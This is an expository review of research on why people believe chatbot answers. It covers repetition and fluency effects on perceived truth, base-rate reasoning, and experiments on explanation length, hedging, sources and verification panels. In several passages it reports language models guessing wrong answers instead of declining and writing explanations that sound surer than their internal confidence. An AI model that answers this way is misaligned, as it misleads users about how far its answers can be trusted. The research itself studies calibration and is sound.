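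These findings show that ease of reading can cause belief, but not how much more people believe a chatbot because it writes clearly, since a chatbot's prose differs from human writing more in wording and organisation than in print colour. Ease also seems to work mainly by contrast. Stump and colleagues cite an experiment in which the truth effect appeared only when easy and difficult statements were mixed. Someone who reads an easy chatbot answer after a difficult technical document may therefore find the ease striking, while someone who reads such answers all day may hardly notice it.

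### Confidence and the credibility of the source

Repetition also makes people surer of their judgements. Stump and colleagues analysed three data sets from 247 people. Participants first sorted trivia statements by topic. Ten minutes later they judged 30 of these statements and 30 new ones as true or false, and rated their certainty from 1 to 6. A week later they did the same with different statements, half of them from the original list.

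After ten minutes, participants were 0.62 to 0.75 points more certain about repeated statements, depending on the data set. After a week, the difference was 0.15 to 0.30 points. The increase after ten minutes was largest when people judged a repeated statement to be true, but they were also more certain when they judged one to be false. Whether the statement was actually true made no systematic difference.

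Someone who has seen a claim before may be more likely to believe it and less likely to look it up. Stump and colleagues cite earlier research linking low confidence with searching for more information, though they did not measure whether people checked claims.

Repetition may also make the source of a claim seem more credible. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility*, a 2025 article in the *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, describes four preregistered experiments on this effect. If the same is true of chatbots, a user who keeps getting the same claims from one system could come to trust it more without checking any of them.

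### Labels, warnings and judging the truth at first reading

Repetition can make a statement more believable even after people are told it is false. In experiments from 1992, Begg and colleagues found that repetition increased belief in statements even when they came from a source that participants had reason to distrust. They distinguished between remembering the source, which takes effort, and finding the statement familiar, which affects judgement automatically.

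Later studies give more mixed results. Ye and colleagues combined 40 effect sizes for statements that came with some sign of falsity at the first encounter. On average the effect reversed, to −0.18, so people rated these statements as less true than new ones. Their supplementary analysis found that the effect varied with the type of sign. It was −0.90 when researchers corrected false statements at the end of the first phase or just before the test, and close to zero when doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that", introduced the statement. With a simple "false" label it was 0.27, although this figure rests on five effect sizes and its interval includes zero.

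General warnings that some of the statements might be false made no reliable difference. Studies that gave such a warning at the first encounter had an average effect of 0.34, compared with 0.44 in studies without one. The notice under many chatbots that the system can make mistakes is also a general warning, since it doesn't mark any particular claim as doubtful.

Asking people to judge accuracy when they first read a statement works better. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, used claims about products with invented brand names. In their first experiment, 527 people read 60 claims. Some were labelled as advertising, some as the results of scientific studies, and some had no label. Advertising made up 60% of the claims for one group and 20% for the other. After doing some simple arithmetic, participants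 rated the truth of those 60 claims and 60 new ones.

People rated claims they had seen before as truer than new ones, whatever the share of advertising. Even a large amount of advertising did not make them discount the feeling that they had seen a claim before. In the second experiment, participants had to judge the truth of each claim when they first read it. This removed the influence of familiarity, and they later rated old and new claims as equally true, whatever the share of advertising.

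The meta-analysis figure of 0.10 is consistent with this result. Ye and colleagues suggest that judging a statement leads people to recall what they know about it, so they depend less on ease. They add that this protection appears to wear off after about two days. That would explain why Hasher and colleagues found an effect in the original experiment even though they asked for a truth rating in every session, since two weeks passed before participants saw the statements again.

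Chatbot users who read an answer just to get the information are in much the same position as the people in Bell's first experiment, while users who stop to ask whether each claim is right resemble those in the second. Asking this prevents a later increase in belief, at least for a short time. But it doesn't identify which claims are false, and users who wrongly judge a claim to be true at first reading will still believe it.

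### False messages that an AI model paraphrased

None of the experiments described so far tested AI-generated text. Hasher, Hassan and Stump and their colleagues used trivia, Reber and Schwarz used the locations of cities, and Bell and colleagues used product claims. A language model can easily restate one claim in many ways, and readers who would notice a repeated sentence may not notice the same claim in different words.

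*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with messages from two real disinformation campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 US presidential election had been stolen and the other that a powerful elite had planned the COVID-19 pandemic. Such campaigns often post an identical message from many accounts. The researchers collected messages of this kind from Twitter and told GPT-3.5-turbo to paraphrase them, keeping the meaning and approximate length but changing the order and as many of the words as possible. GPT-3.5-turbo is much weaker than the OpenAI models now in use. By the researchers' measures, the vocabulary of the paraphrased messages was 44% more varied, while their similarity in meaning was only about 7% lower.

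In the experiment, 1,200 US adults read posts on both topics. One group saw identical copies of a campaign message, another saw AI paraphrases of it, and a control group saw posts without the repetition. In the first two groups, seven of every ten posts repeated the message. Immediately afterwards, participants rated how much they believed the exact claim, a related claim and the campaign's broader story. They also estimated how many other people agreed with the broader story.

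Across all participants, repetition did not reliably raise belief on any of the three measures, contrary to what Dash and colleagues had expected. The largest difference for AI paraphrases was 0.13 points on a six-point scale, for belief in the exact claim, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.29. Identical copies had no reliable effect either. In an unplanned analysis, paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats, but this result only just reached statistical significance and needs a new test.

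Perceived agreement did change. People who had read the paraphrases rated support for the broader story 1.7 points higher than the control group did (interval 0.2 to 3.2). For identical copies, the increase was 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The direct comparison between the paraphrase and copy groups also showed no significant difference. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that repeated AI-written messages make a view seem more widely held, but it doesn't establish that the effect depends on varying the wording.

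Belief may not have risen as it does with trivia for several reasons. Participants mostly rejected the claims, with average belief between 2.5 and 2.9 out of 6, and many may have known about the campaigns for years. They also recognised that the posts were meant to persuade. When asked whether the writers were trying to convince them, they gave average ratings above 5 out of 6 for both kinds of repetition. In addition, Dash and colleagues did not mix repeated claims with new ones in a single set of ratings, as trivia experiments usually do, so the claims in a set differed less in how easy they were to read. The study therefore can't rule out that AI paraphrasing affects belief in claims that readers find plausible and have no strong views about.

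Those are the claims people usually ask chatbots about. Someone who asks two chatbots the same question, or asks one chatbot on two days, will often get the same claim in different words and may count it as two confirmations, even if the claim is wrong. Dash and colleagues did not examine this. They told participants that the posts came from a real social media feed, so their results concern AI text that readers had no reason to think was written by AI.

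## When the sense of correctness tracks truth

Researchers who study repetition usually repeat as many false statements as true ones, so in their experiments a familiar statement is no more likely to be true than a new one. Outside the laboratory, familiar statements may well be more likely to be true. For example, someone who has heard hundreds of times that Paris is the capital of France has probably never heard that Lyon is. Familiarity and ease can therefore mislead people in an experiment and still be good guides to truth elsewhere. Whether they are good guides for a chatbot user depends partly on what the chatbot writes.

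### Cue validity

Unkelbach and Greifeneder's *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making* analyses ease with a scheme that the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. The scheme describes how people use cues to infer properties they cannot perceive directly. For example, the eye receives a flat image, so people judge distance from cues such as overlap and texture. An object that partly hides another is always the nearer of the two. A dense texture usually means that a surface is far away, but it can have other causes.

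Cue validity is how strongly a cue correlates with the property being judged in a given environment. Brunswik distinguished it from the weight that people give the cue. Judgement suffers when the weight and the validity don't match, for instance when people rate a company's shares more highly because its name is easy to pronounce. Readers can't see directly whether a sentence is true, just as they can't see distance directly, but they can use cues such as how easy the sentence is to read. The validity of that cue depends on which statements they come across. An experimenter who chooses the statements can measure how much weight readers give to ease, but not how valid it is in their daily lives.

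### Ease in a world of mostly true statements

Reber and Unkelbach argued in 2010 that people are justified in treating ease of processing as a sign of truth, provided that most of the statements they meet are true. They relied on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. On this view, a person can be justified in trusting ease without knowing why it works.

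Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a statement is true when a person finds it fluent, meaning easy to process:

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{fluent}) = \frac{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{true})\,P(\text{true})}{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{true})\,P(\text{true}) + P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{false})\,P(\text{false})}$$

$P(\text{true})$ is the base rate, the proportion of true statements among those the person has met before. $P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{true})$ is the chance that a true statement has become fluent through exposure, and $P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{false})$ is the same chance for a false one. Reber and Unkelbach assume that these two chances are equal, because hearing a claim should make it easier to process by the same amount whether or not it is true, as long as the person doesn't know which. The equal terms cancel. Since $P(\text{true})$ and $P(\text{false})$ add up to 1, this leaves

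$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{fluent}) = P(\text{true})$$

If 90% of the statements a person has encountered are true, any one of them has a 90% chance of being true, whether or not it is fluent. The argument therefore depends entirely on the base rate.

People do not accept every statement that feels easy. In an experiment that Reber and Unkelbach use as a guide, 71 students judged about 59% of repeated statements to be true. Rounding this to 60%, suppose that 90 out of 100 repeated statements are true. The students would accept 54 of the 90 true statements and 6 of the 10 false ones. They would be right about the 54 true statements they accepted and the 4 false ones they rejected:

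$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58$$

That is better than the 50% they would get by tossing a coin, though someone who simply believed all 100 statements would be right 90% of the time. More generally, if $t$ is the proportion of statements that are true and $j$ the proportion that people judge true, regardless of which are which, then

$$\text{accuracy} = tj + (1-t)(1-j) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(t-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(j-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

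A tendency to judge statements true improves accuracy when more than half of them are true and reduces it when fewer than half are. When exactly half are true, as in many experiments, the tendency doesn't affect accuracy.

The students in the example can't tell true statements from false ones, despite the 58% figure, because they accept 60% of each. If their confidence depended only on ease, their AUC for these statements would be 0.5. A higher base rate wouldn't make the feeling any better at separating true repeated statements from false ones.

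A cue can sort them only if it is more common with one kind than with the other. The likelihood ratio measures this. For ease, it is $P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{true})$ divided by $P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{false})$, and it shows how much the cue should change the odds:

$$\text{odds of truth after the cue} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{odds before}$$

Reber and Unkelbach assume a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. One of their reviewers considered all possible statements, not only those a person has met. Suppose that only one in 1,000 is true, and that a true statement has a one-in-three chance of being fluent while a false one has a one-in-1,000 chance. The likelihood ratio is then about 333, yet a fluent statement has only about a one-in-four chance of being true, because true statements are so rare. Fluent claims can therefore be mostly false even when fluency is a strong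 cue, and nearly all correct even when it is a useless one.

### Is the base rate high?

Reber and Unkelbach had no direct count of the true and false statements people encounter, but they offer some reasons to think most are true. Speakers mostly say what they believe. Reference works contain few errors, and a comparison they cite of cancer information in Wikipedia and a professional database found inaccuracies of less than 2% in both. Errors also tend to differ from one another. The height of the Great Pyramid has one correct figure and many plausible wrong ones, so the correct figure should come up more often than any particular mistake. True statements also fit together, and people more easily process words that form a coherent set.

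If true statements agree with one another more than false ones do, they should become easier to process than false ones, which would raise the likelihood ratio above 1. Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that ease of processing would then be a better cue to truth than their calculation implies. They leave this effect out because they knew of no evidence that false statements become harder to process.

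The reasoning about scattered errors fails when many people repeat the same mistake, as they do with the yellow sun. It also fails when someone benefits from repeating a falsehood. Reber and Unkelbach mention advertising and political campaigns, as well as authoritarian regimes that suppress true statements so that people don't become familiar with them. They warn that their argument does not justify disbelieving a statement just because it is new.

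How much the argument proves depends on how accurate a process must be to count as reliable. Goldman's theory requires a high proportion of true beliefs, while Reber and Unkelbach accept anything better than chance. An accuracy of 58% meets their standard, but few people would want to rely on it to decide a dose of medicine. The argument is best read as a reply to the claim that trusting ease is irrational. It doesn't justify skipping a check when an error would have serious consequences.

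### How people learn what ease means

If the value of ease as a sign of truth depends on the environment, people should be able to learn to interpret it differently. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, tested this by varying whether true or false statements were easier to read. In a training phase, participants judged statements such as "A day has 24 hours" and "Aluminium is heavier than gold". Some participants saw the true statements in high-contrast print and the false ones in low contrast, while others saw the reverse. Participants then judged statements whose truth they were unlikely to know, such as that cactuses can reproduce by parthenogenesis (without fertilisation).

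People who had seen true statements in clear print went on to judge clearly printed statements true more often, as people normally do. The opposite training reversed the effect, so that people judged harder-to-read statements true more often. They might have learned only a rule about print, so Unkelbach ran another experiment in which all the final statements were black on white and half of them were repeated. People who had learned to associate clear print with falsehood now judged new statements true more often than repeated ones. They seem to have learned something about ease of processing in general and applied it to the ease that came from repetition. However, in later experiments that varied colour contrast and repetition independently, a reversal learned with contrast did not carry over to repetition.

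The wording of a question can also change how people interpret familiarity, without training. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, showed participants 20 statements for two and a half seconds each, then asked about these and 20 new ones. In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each statement had been used as fake news on social media. They said yes to 56% of the repeated statements and 41% of the new ones. A smaller experiment, with 49 people, gave a similar result.

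In a further experiment with 200 people, Corneille and colleagues asked about truth or falsehood without mentioning social media:

| Question | "Yes" to repeated statements | "Yes" to new statements |
|---|---|---|
| Has it been used as fake news on social media? | 56% | 41% |
| Is it true? | 69% | 51% |
| Is it false? | 40% | 48% |

Repetition lowered the number of "false" judgements, so it did not simply make people say yes to any question. Nor did it make statements seem better in every respect, since people judged repeated ones to be fake news more often. Corneille and colleagues conclude that people interpret the ease of processing a statement according to what they have learned about the setting, and that many associate social media with falsehoods that spread widely.

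Their fake-news question was about circulation as well as falsehood, so a simpler explanation is possible. Someone who feels they have seen a claim before may reasonably take that as evidence that it has been circulating. Either way, interpreting familiarity differently did not make people more accurate. In all the experiments, whether a statement was true made no reliable difference to their judgements.

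People can learn that ease goes with truth only if true statements feel easier than false ones at least some of the time. *Truth feels easy* (Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues, 2021) reports five experiments on this difference, with 712 participants. Participants rated statements they knew to be true as easier to read than statements they knew to be false. They also found correct calculations easier to read and listen to than incorrect ones. When participants didn't know whether statements were true, they found true and false ones equally easy to read. The paper concludes that ease is associated with believing a statement is true, not with whether it is actually true.

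This supports the idea that people have had a chance to learn the link between ease of reading and truth, but the link is of limited use. Ease of reading distinguishes true claims from false ones when readers already know the answer, which is when they least need help. A reader who is convinced of a false claim should find it easy to read too. When readers don't know the answer, the result agrees with Reber and Unkelbach's assumption that the likelihood ratio is 1.

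### Recognising a name

Some cues based on memory help people tell right answers from wrong ones, even when they know very little. In 2002 the psychologists Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. The German students did better, although they had often heard only of San Diego. The psychologists explained this with the recognition heuristic, in which a person who recognises only one of two things infers that it is the larger or more important one.

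The recognition heuristic, which is to guess that the city you recognise is larger than the one you don't, works because larger cities get more coverage in foreign newspapers and people come to recognise the cities they read about. A student who recognises both names cannot use the heuristic and has to rely on whatever else they know, which may be less informative.

A calculation with invented figures shows how knowing less can help. Suppose that recognition picks the larger of two cities 80% of the time and that other knowledge does so 60% of the time. Someone who recognises all of 100 cities will be right about 60% of pairs. Someone who recognises only 50 of them will recognise exactly one city in about half of all pairs and be right 80% of the time. They will recognise both cities in about a quarter of pairs and be right 60% of the time, and neither in the remaining quarter, where they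 will be right 50% of the time by guessing. Overall, they will be right about 68% of the time.

Reber and Unkelbach liken the recognition heuristic to trusting statements that are easy to process. Both can lead to true beliefs without the person knowing why. People also stop relying on recognition when they know they recognize a city for some reason other than its size. For example, people who know that Chernobyl is famous for a nuclear accident don't infer that it is a large city.

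How well recognition works as a guide to the truth depends on the question. Most foreigners recognise Sydney more readily than Canberra, which helps them judge which city is larger but misleads them about which is the capital of Australia. With a chatbot's answer, it also depends on what kind of mistakes the system makes. If its wrong answers tend to be obscure or invented names, a reader who recognises the name has some reason to believe the answer. If it tends to give the best-known name of the right kind, as in the example that wrongly places Yale in Massachusetts, recognition will make its errors more convincing.

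### Confidence in the popular answer

A similar problem affects people's confidence in their own answers. Their confidence may depend on how popular an answer is rather than whether it is correct, even though on most quizzes people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. In 2008 Koriat found that on general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, people who chose the more common answer were more confident than those who chose the other one. This held even when most people got the question wrong, so those who chose the wrong answer were more confident than those who chose the right one.

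People did not need to know what others had answered to feel more confident in the popular answer. In Koriat's later explanation, each person thinks of a few considerations for or against an answer and is more confident the more these agree. People with similar backgrounds think of much the same considerations, so the popular answer is also the one for which individuals find the most consistent support.

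Suppose that 70% of the considerations people might think of favour "Sydney" as the capital of Australia and 30% favour "Canberra". Each person thinks of three at random and goes with the majority. About 78% will choose Sydney. All three considerations will agree for 44% of the people who choose Sydney, but for only 12.5% of those who choose Canberra. The Sydney group will therefore be more confident on average, although Sydney is wrong. If the percentages were reversed, confidence would be a good guide to the truth.

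Like ease, confidence is a better guide to correctness in some environments than in others. On a quiz where the majority is usually right, confidence will distinguish correct answers from wrong ones well, but a researcher who collects only trick questions can make people more confident when they are wrong. Neither result alone shows how well people judge their own knowledge.

Language models learn from text that people have written, so they can repeat common mistakes. When they do, most readers will already lean towards the wrong answer and feel sure of it, and the chatbot's reply will seem to confirm it. A reader may mistake this for agreement between two independent sources, when both answers come from the same widely shared mistake. But a model's error about an obscure date is unlikely to match anything the reader believes, so this kind of confidence gives them no reason to accept or doubt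 it.

### When true and false answers read alike

Good prose may have been a better sign of truth before AI systems could write. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain this with the economic theory of signalling. Polished, articulate text used to take education and editing, so writers who produced it were more likely to be competent. With a language model, producing it takes almost no effort, whether or not the content is right.

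Suppose that on some subject 80% of accurate texts used to be well written, compared with 40% of inaccurate ones, so good writing had a likelihood ratio of 2. If 70% of all texts were accurate, a well-written one had an 82% chance of being accurate and a badly written one a 44% chance. If a model writes everything equally well, the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and every text has the same 70% chance of being accurate. Readers lose a reason to trust accurate texts and, perhaps more importantly, a reason to doubt inaccurate ones.

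Readers may still be right to believe most of what a chatbot writes, because the base rate may be high. For a chatbot, the base rate is the proportion of the answers it gives that are correct. This depends on how many questions it can answer and on what it does with the rest. If $a$ is the proportion of questions it answers correctly and $g$ is how often it gives a wrong answer to the others instead of declining, then

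$$\text{proportion of given answers that are right} = \frac{a}{a + (1-a)\,g}$$

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures $g$ and calls it the hallucination rate. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, it is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort was 59% in November 2026, when the firm published *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). For Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, it was 4% in October. Imagine that two systems with these rates each face 100 questions and can answer 80 of them:

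| | Guesses on 59% of the rest | Guesses on 4% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| No full answer | 8.2 | 19.2 |
| Proportion of given answers that are right | 87% | 99% |

The figure of 80 is invented, and it is the same for both systems only to isolate the effect of guessing. Real models also differ in how much they know. Even so, 87% is realistic for a hard test. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, answered 79% of the questions correctly, the highest proportion of any model. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong, and about 87% of the answers it gave were right.

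A low rate of guessing doesn't by itself make a system's answers reliable. A much smaller model, LFM3-1.7B, had a guessing rate of 8%. If it could answer 10 of the 100 questions, it would give about 7 wrong answers, and 58% of its answers would be right.

The rate can also change a lot between releases. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. If 80 of 100 questions were answerable, this would raise the proportion of right answers among those given from 81% to 89%. Users who had learned how far to trust the older model would need to learn again, and the polish of the new model's prose would not help them.

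Everyday questions are mostly easier than those on the test. If a system can answer 98 out of 100, about 99% of its answers will be right even if it guesses on 59% of the others. People who mostly ask such questions will find that easily read answers nearly always turn out to be right, and by Reber and Unkelbach's argument they are justified in believing them. They run into trouble when they ask something harder, where the figure might be 87% or lower. Unkelbach and Greifeneder point out that experienced readers of crime novels learn to distrust the obvious suspect. Those readers know they are reading a crime novel, but a chatbot user may not realise that a question is on a topic where the system often guesses, because the answer reads the same as all the others.

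Answers that are all easy to read may not always make people more credulous, though. Ease of reading seems to sway belief mainly by contrast with harder text, so when all the answers are equally easy to read, ease may have little influence on which ones a reader believes. It would then do little to mislead readers, but it would not help them find errors either.

### An experiment with fluent falsehoods

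Zhang and colleagues tested whether readers can tell true text from false text when both are polished. They prepared short, scholarly-looking summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some were accurate, while others contained invented details, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China or a molecule called "Theanine-B", but matched the accurate ones in length, tone and style. The 81 participants were fluent in English and did not consider themselves experts on the topics. Each read three summaries and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

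Each participant saw one summary with no label, one with a "Made with AI" banner, and one with a panel that showed how many of its claims had support:

| Display | False text | True text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Panel showing verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

Without a label, people did not rate the false texts significantly less favourably than the true one (p = .43). Some participants' comments suggest that they relied on style. One judged accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed".

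The result is weaker evidence than it appears because of how Zhang and colleagues assigned the texts. Among the unlabelled summaries, the false ones were about silk and matcha, the true one was about quantum computing, and different people rated them. Readers may find claims about tea more believable than claims about qubits, whether or not they are true. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that readers couldn't tell the texts apart. A rough calculation from the reported p-value suggests that the data are compatible with readers rating true text up to about 0.7 points higher than false text.

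The experiment also doesn't establish that good writing caused the belief, since there were no badly written versions for comparison. And because Zhang and colleagues matched the false texts to the true ones, the study can't show whether a chatbot's real errors read as smoothly as its correct answers. It does illustrate how little help recognition can be. Someone who knows little Chinese history can't tell that the Hua Dynasty is fictional just from not having heard of it, because they wouldn't recognise many of the real dynasties either.

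Zhang and colleagues propose the panel as a remedy. It displays what they call "provenance density", which is roughly how much outside evidence supports the claims in a text. The aim is to give readers a cue with a likelihood ratio well above 1. The software would split a text into separate claims, search the web for each, and weight the results by relevance and the site's reputation. It would also have the model answer the same question five times and lower the score if the answers contradicted one another.

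The researchers set the panel by hand instead of showing participants the software's scores, so it always showed strong support for true texts and none for false ones. The 4.15-point difference is therefore what a perfect panel might achieve. It also comes from few materials, since the only false text shown with the panel was about matcha. A panel that wrongly showed "5/5 claims verified" might be just as persuasive, but the study didn't test this.

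Zhang and colleagues tested the software separately on 200 answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model far weaker than current ones. Of these, 150 answered questions that invite popular misconceptions and 50 concerned recent events. Another model judged 41 of the answers to be false. The full score had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Web evidence alone scored 0.47, partly because a search can find plenty of support for a popular misconception. Agreement among the model's repeated answers was the best signal, with an AUC of 0.60. It reached 0.92 on recent events, but only three of those answers were false.

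Checking whether a model repeats the same answer resembles the process that Koriat believes produces human confidence, and it has the same weakness. The software can detect when a model is guessing, since its answers may vary, but a model that has learned a popular misconception may give the same wrong answer all five times, and the software will treat that agreement as evidence that the answer is correct.

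## What users read into length, certainty, explanations and sources

A reader who gets a single answer from a chatbot can't see whether the model would give the same answer again. They can see how long the answer is, how certain it sounds, and whether it comes with reasons or a list of web pages. Researchers have varied these features to learn how people interpret them. A feature can change how much people trust the answers overall, and it can also change how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. Many of the experiments measured only overall trust.

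### What readers get from a default explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) directly measured discrimination, meaning how well people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Their 301 participants, all living in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers, usually with an explanation. They estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing a figure for the model's own confidence. Some participants got exam-style multiple-choice questions on subjects such as high-school physics, answered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others got trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini.

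The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence. For a multiple-choice question, they used the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose, relative to the other letters. For a trivia question, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability it assigned to "true".

In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read explanations that the models had written without any instructions about tone or length:

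| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' ratings | ECE of the model's confidence | ECE of readers' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.104 | 0.264 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.154 | 0.291 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.141 | 0.165 |

GPT-3.5's internal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75% of the time, but readers' ratings were higher for the right answer only 59% of the time. The model's internal confidence therefore helped identify doubtful answers, but little of that information reached the people reading the explanations. Readers who thought they knew a subject weren't much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the same measure (AUC), those who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% scored 0.600 for GPT-3.5, against 0.579 for the rest, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

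Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations might sound surer than its internal confidence warrants. Developers train models partly on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model also writes its explanation after it has chosen an answer, so the most probable continuation may be text that supports that answer, even if the answer was doubtful. The researchers did not test either idea.

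All three models are old and far weaker than current ones. The researchers also picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made errors unusually common. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly but only 63% of those in the experiment. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got 55% and 50% of theirs right. Someone who expected GPT-4o mini to be right 85% of the time would have been overconfident in the experiment but well calibrated on the larger sample. The finding that people overestimate AI answers therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions. The low AUC depends on it less directly, although a different mix could still change it.

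### Length and expressed certainty

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and tone of the answers that the other 179 participants read. Each answer was worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and came with a long explanation, a short one or none, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Long explanations typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones between 24 and 34. Answers without an explanation had about nine words. The researchers assigned these styles regardless of the model's actual confidence.

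On average, people gave higher trust ratings to answers with long explanations than to those with short ones, and the lowest ratings to bare answers. Longer explanations didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, where 0.5 is chance, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no difference.

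Both AUCs are lower than the figure of about 0.59 for default explanations, probably because of the study's design. The researchers assigned the wording regardless of the model's confidence, so it was not a valid cue. Readers still relied on it, giving clearly higher ratings to "sure" than to "somewhat sure", and clearly higher ratings to "somewhat sure" than to "not sure".

A more assertive tone is not always more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 US adults judged factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, read an AI response, and judged them again. The responses were hedged, with phrases such as "it is not clear", plain, or emphatic, with words such as "undoubtedly". On average, hedged responses moved people's beliefs 10.6 points towards the AI's position, plain ones 15.6 and emphatic ones 13.2. People were also more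 likely to change sides after plain responses than after hedged ones, but emphatic responses had no such reliable advantage.

This seems to conflict with the first study, where people gave the highest ratings to the surest wording, but the two studies used different middle levels. In the first it was a hedge, "I am somewhat sure", whereas here it was a plain response that expressed no doubt. Both studies fit the idea that hedging lowers belief, while adding "undoubtedly" to an unhedged statement does little to raise it. Wu and colleagues noticed that their language model left out hedges unless they asked for them, so its default tone was the one that moved people most.

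The experiment also varied detail. Detailed responses had at least two citations, two facts and two statistics, while sparse ones had one citation, one fact and at most one statistic. Detailed responses moved beliefs about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position and made people more likely to change sides. Because citations, facts and statistics varied together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

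The study also cannot show whether tone or detail affects how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The AI was always right on the factual claims, so there were no errors to detect, and anything that made people believe it more also made them more accurate. The share of correct judgements rose from 63.3% before the AI's response to 80.0% after it. The researchers also excluded ten people who scored below 50% on these claims, some of whom may have been the most resistant to the AI.

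In 9.8% of cases, readers misreported which side the AI had taken, and these readers often moved away from its actual position. Some apparent distrust of AI answers may therefore come from misreading them.

### Wording that follows the model's confidence

If readers respond to expressions of certainty, a developer could make those expressions informative. Steyvers and colleagues estimated how much this would help by reusing the ratings from their second experiment. They kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, the matching wording was "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%.

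Among the remaining ratings, readers' AUC was 0.694 for GPT-3.5, 0.652 for PaLM 2 and 0.689 for GPT-4o mini. Compared with the default explanations, this closes about 65%, 35% and 51% of the gap between the readers and the models' internal confidence. Calibration also improved, with ECE falling from 0.264 to 0.150 for GPT-3.5, from 0.291 to 0.225 for PaLM 2 and from 0.165 to 0.111 for GPT-4o mini. Of all the changes to an answer's text in these experiments, matched wording has the clearest evidence of improving discrimination. It is also part of the text people already read, unlike a percentage displayed next to the answer.

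However, this was a simulation, and no participant used a system whose wording always matched its confidence. People who used one might learn to rely on the wording more, or start to skip over it. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still above the 0.589 for default explanations. Another experiment, with 81 people, had the models rewrite their default explanations in a more or less confident tone. The results were similar, with AUCs of 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2.

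Asking a model to express doubt can also change its answer. In one question, a moving cart hits a second cart and sticks to it, and the right answer was that both then have the same velocity. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to explain briefly why it was not sure of this, it wrote that a different option was correct. Some readers may have reacted to such contradictions as well as to the words "not sure".

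Matched wording helped participants judge the AI's answers, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate, because people who recognised a doubtful answer usually had no better one to give. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answer after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

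### Explanations and contradictions

Most chatbots explain their answers without being asked, and readers may reasonably hope that an explanation will help them notice mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 US adults. Each participant answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Theta was right on half of the questions, but participants didn't know that. Its responses came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources.

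The researchers measured how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's:

| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

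The difference is a rough measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, and zero means they accepted both equally often. It starts out negative because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. On such questions the wrong answer tends to sound more plausible, so people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when they saw only Theta's answer.

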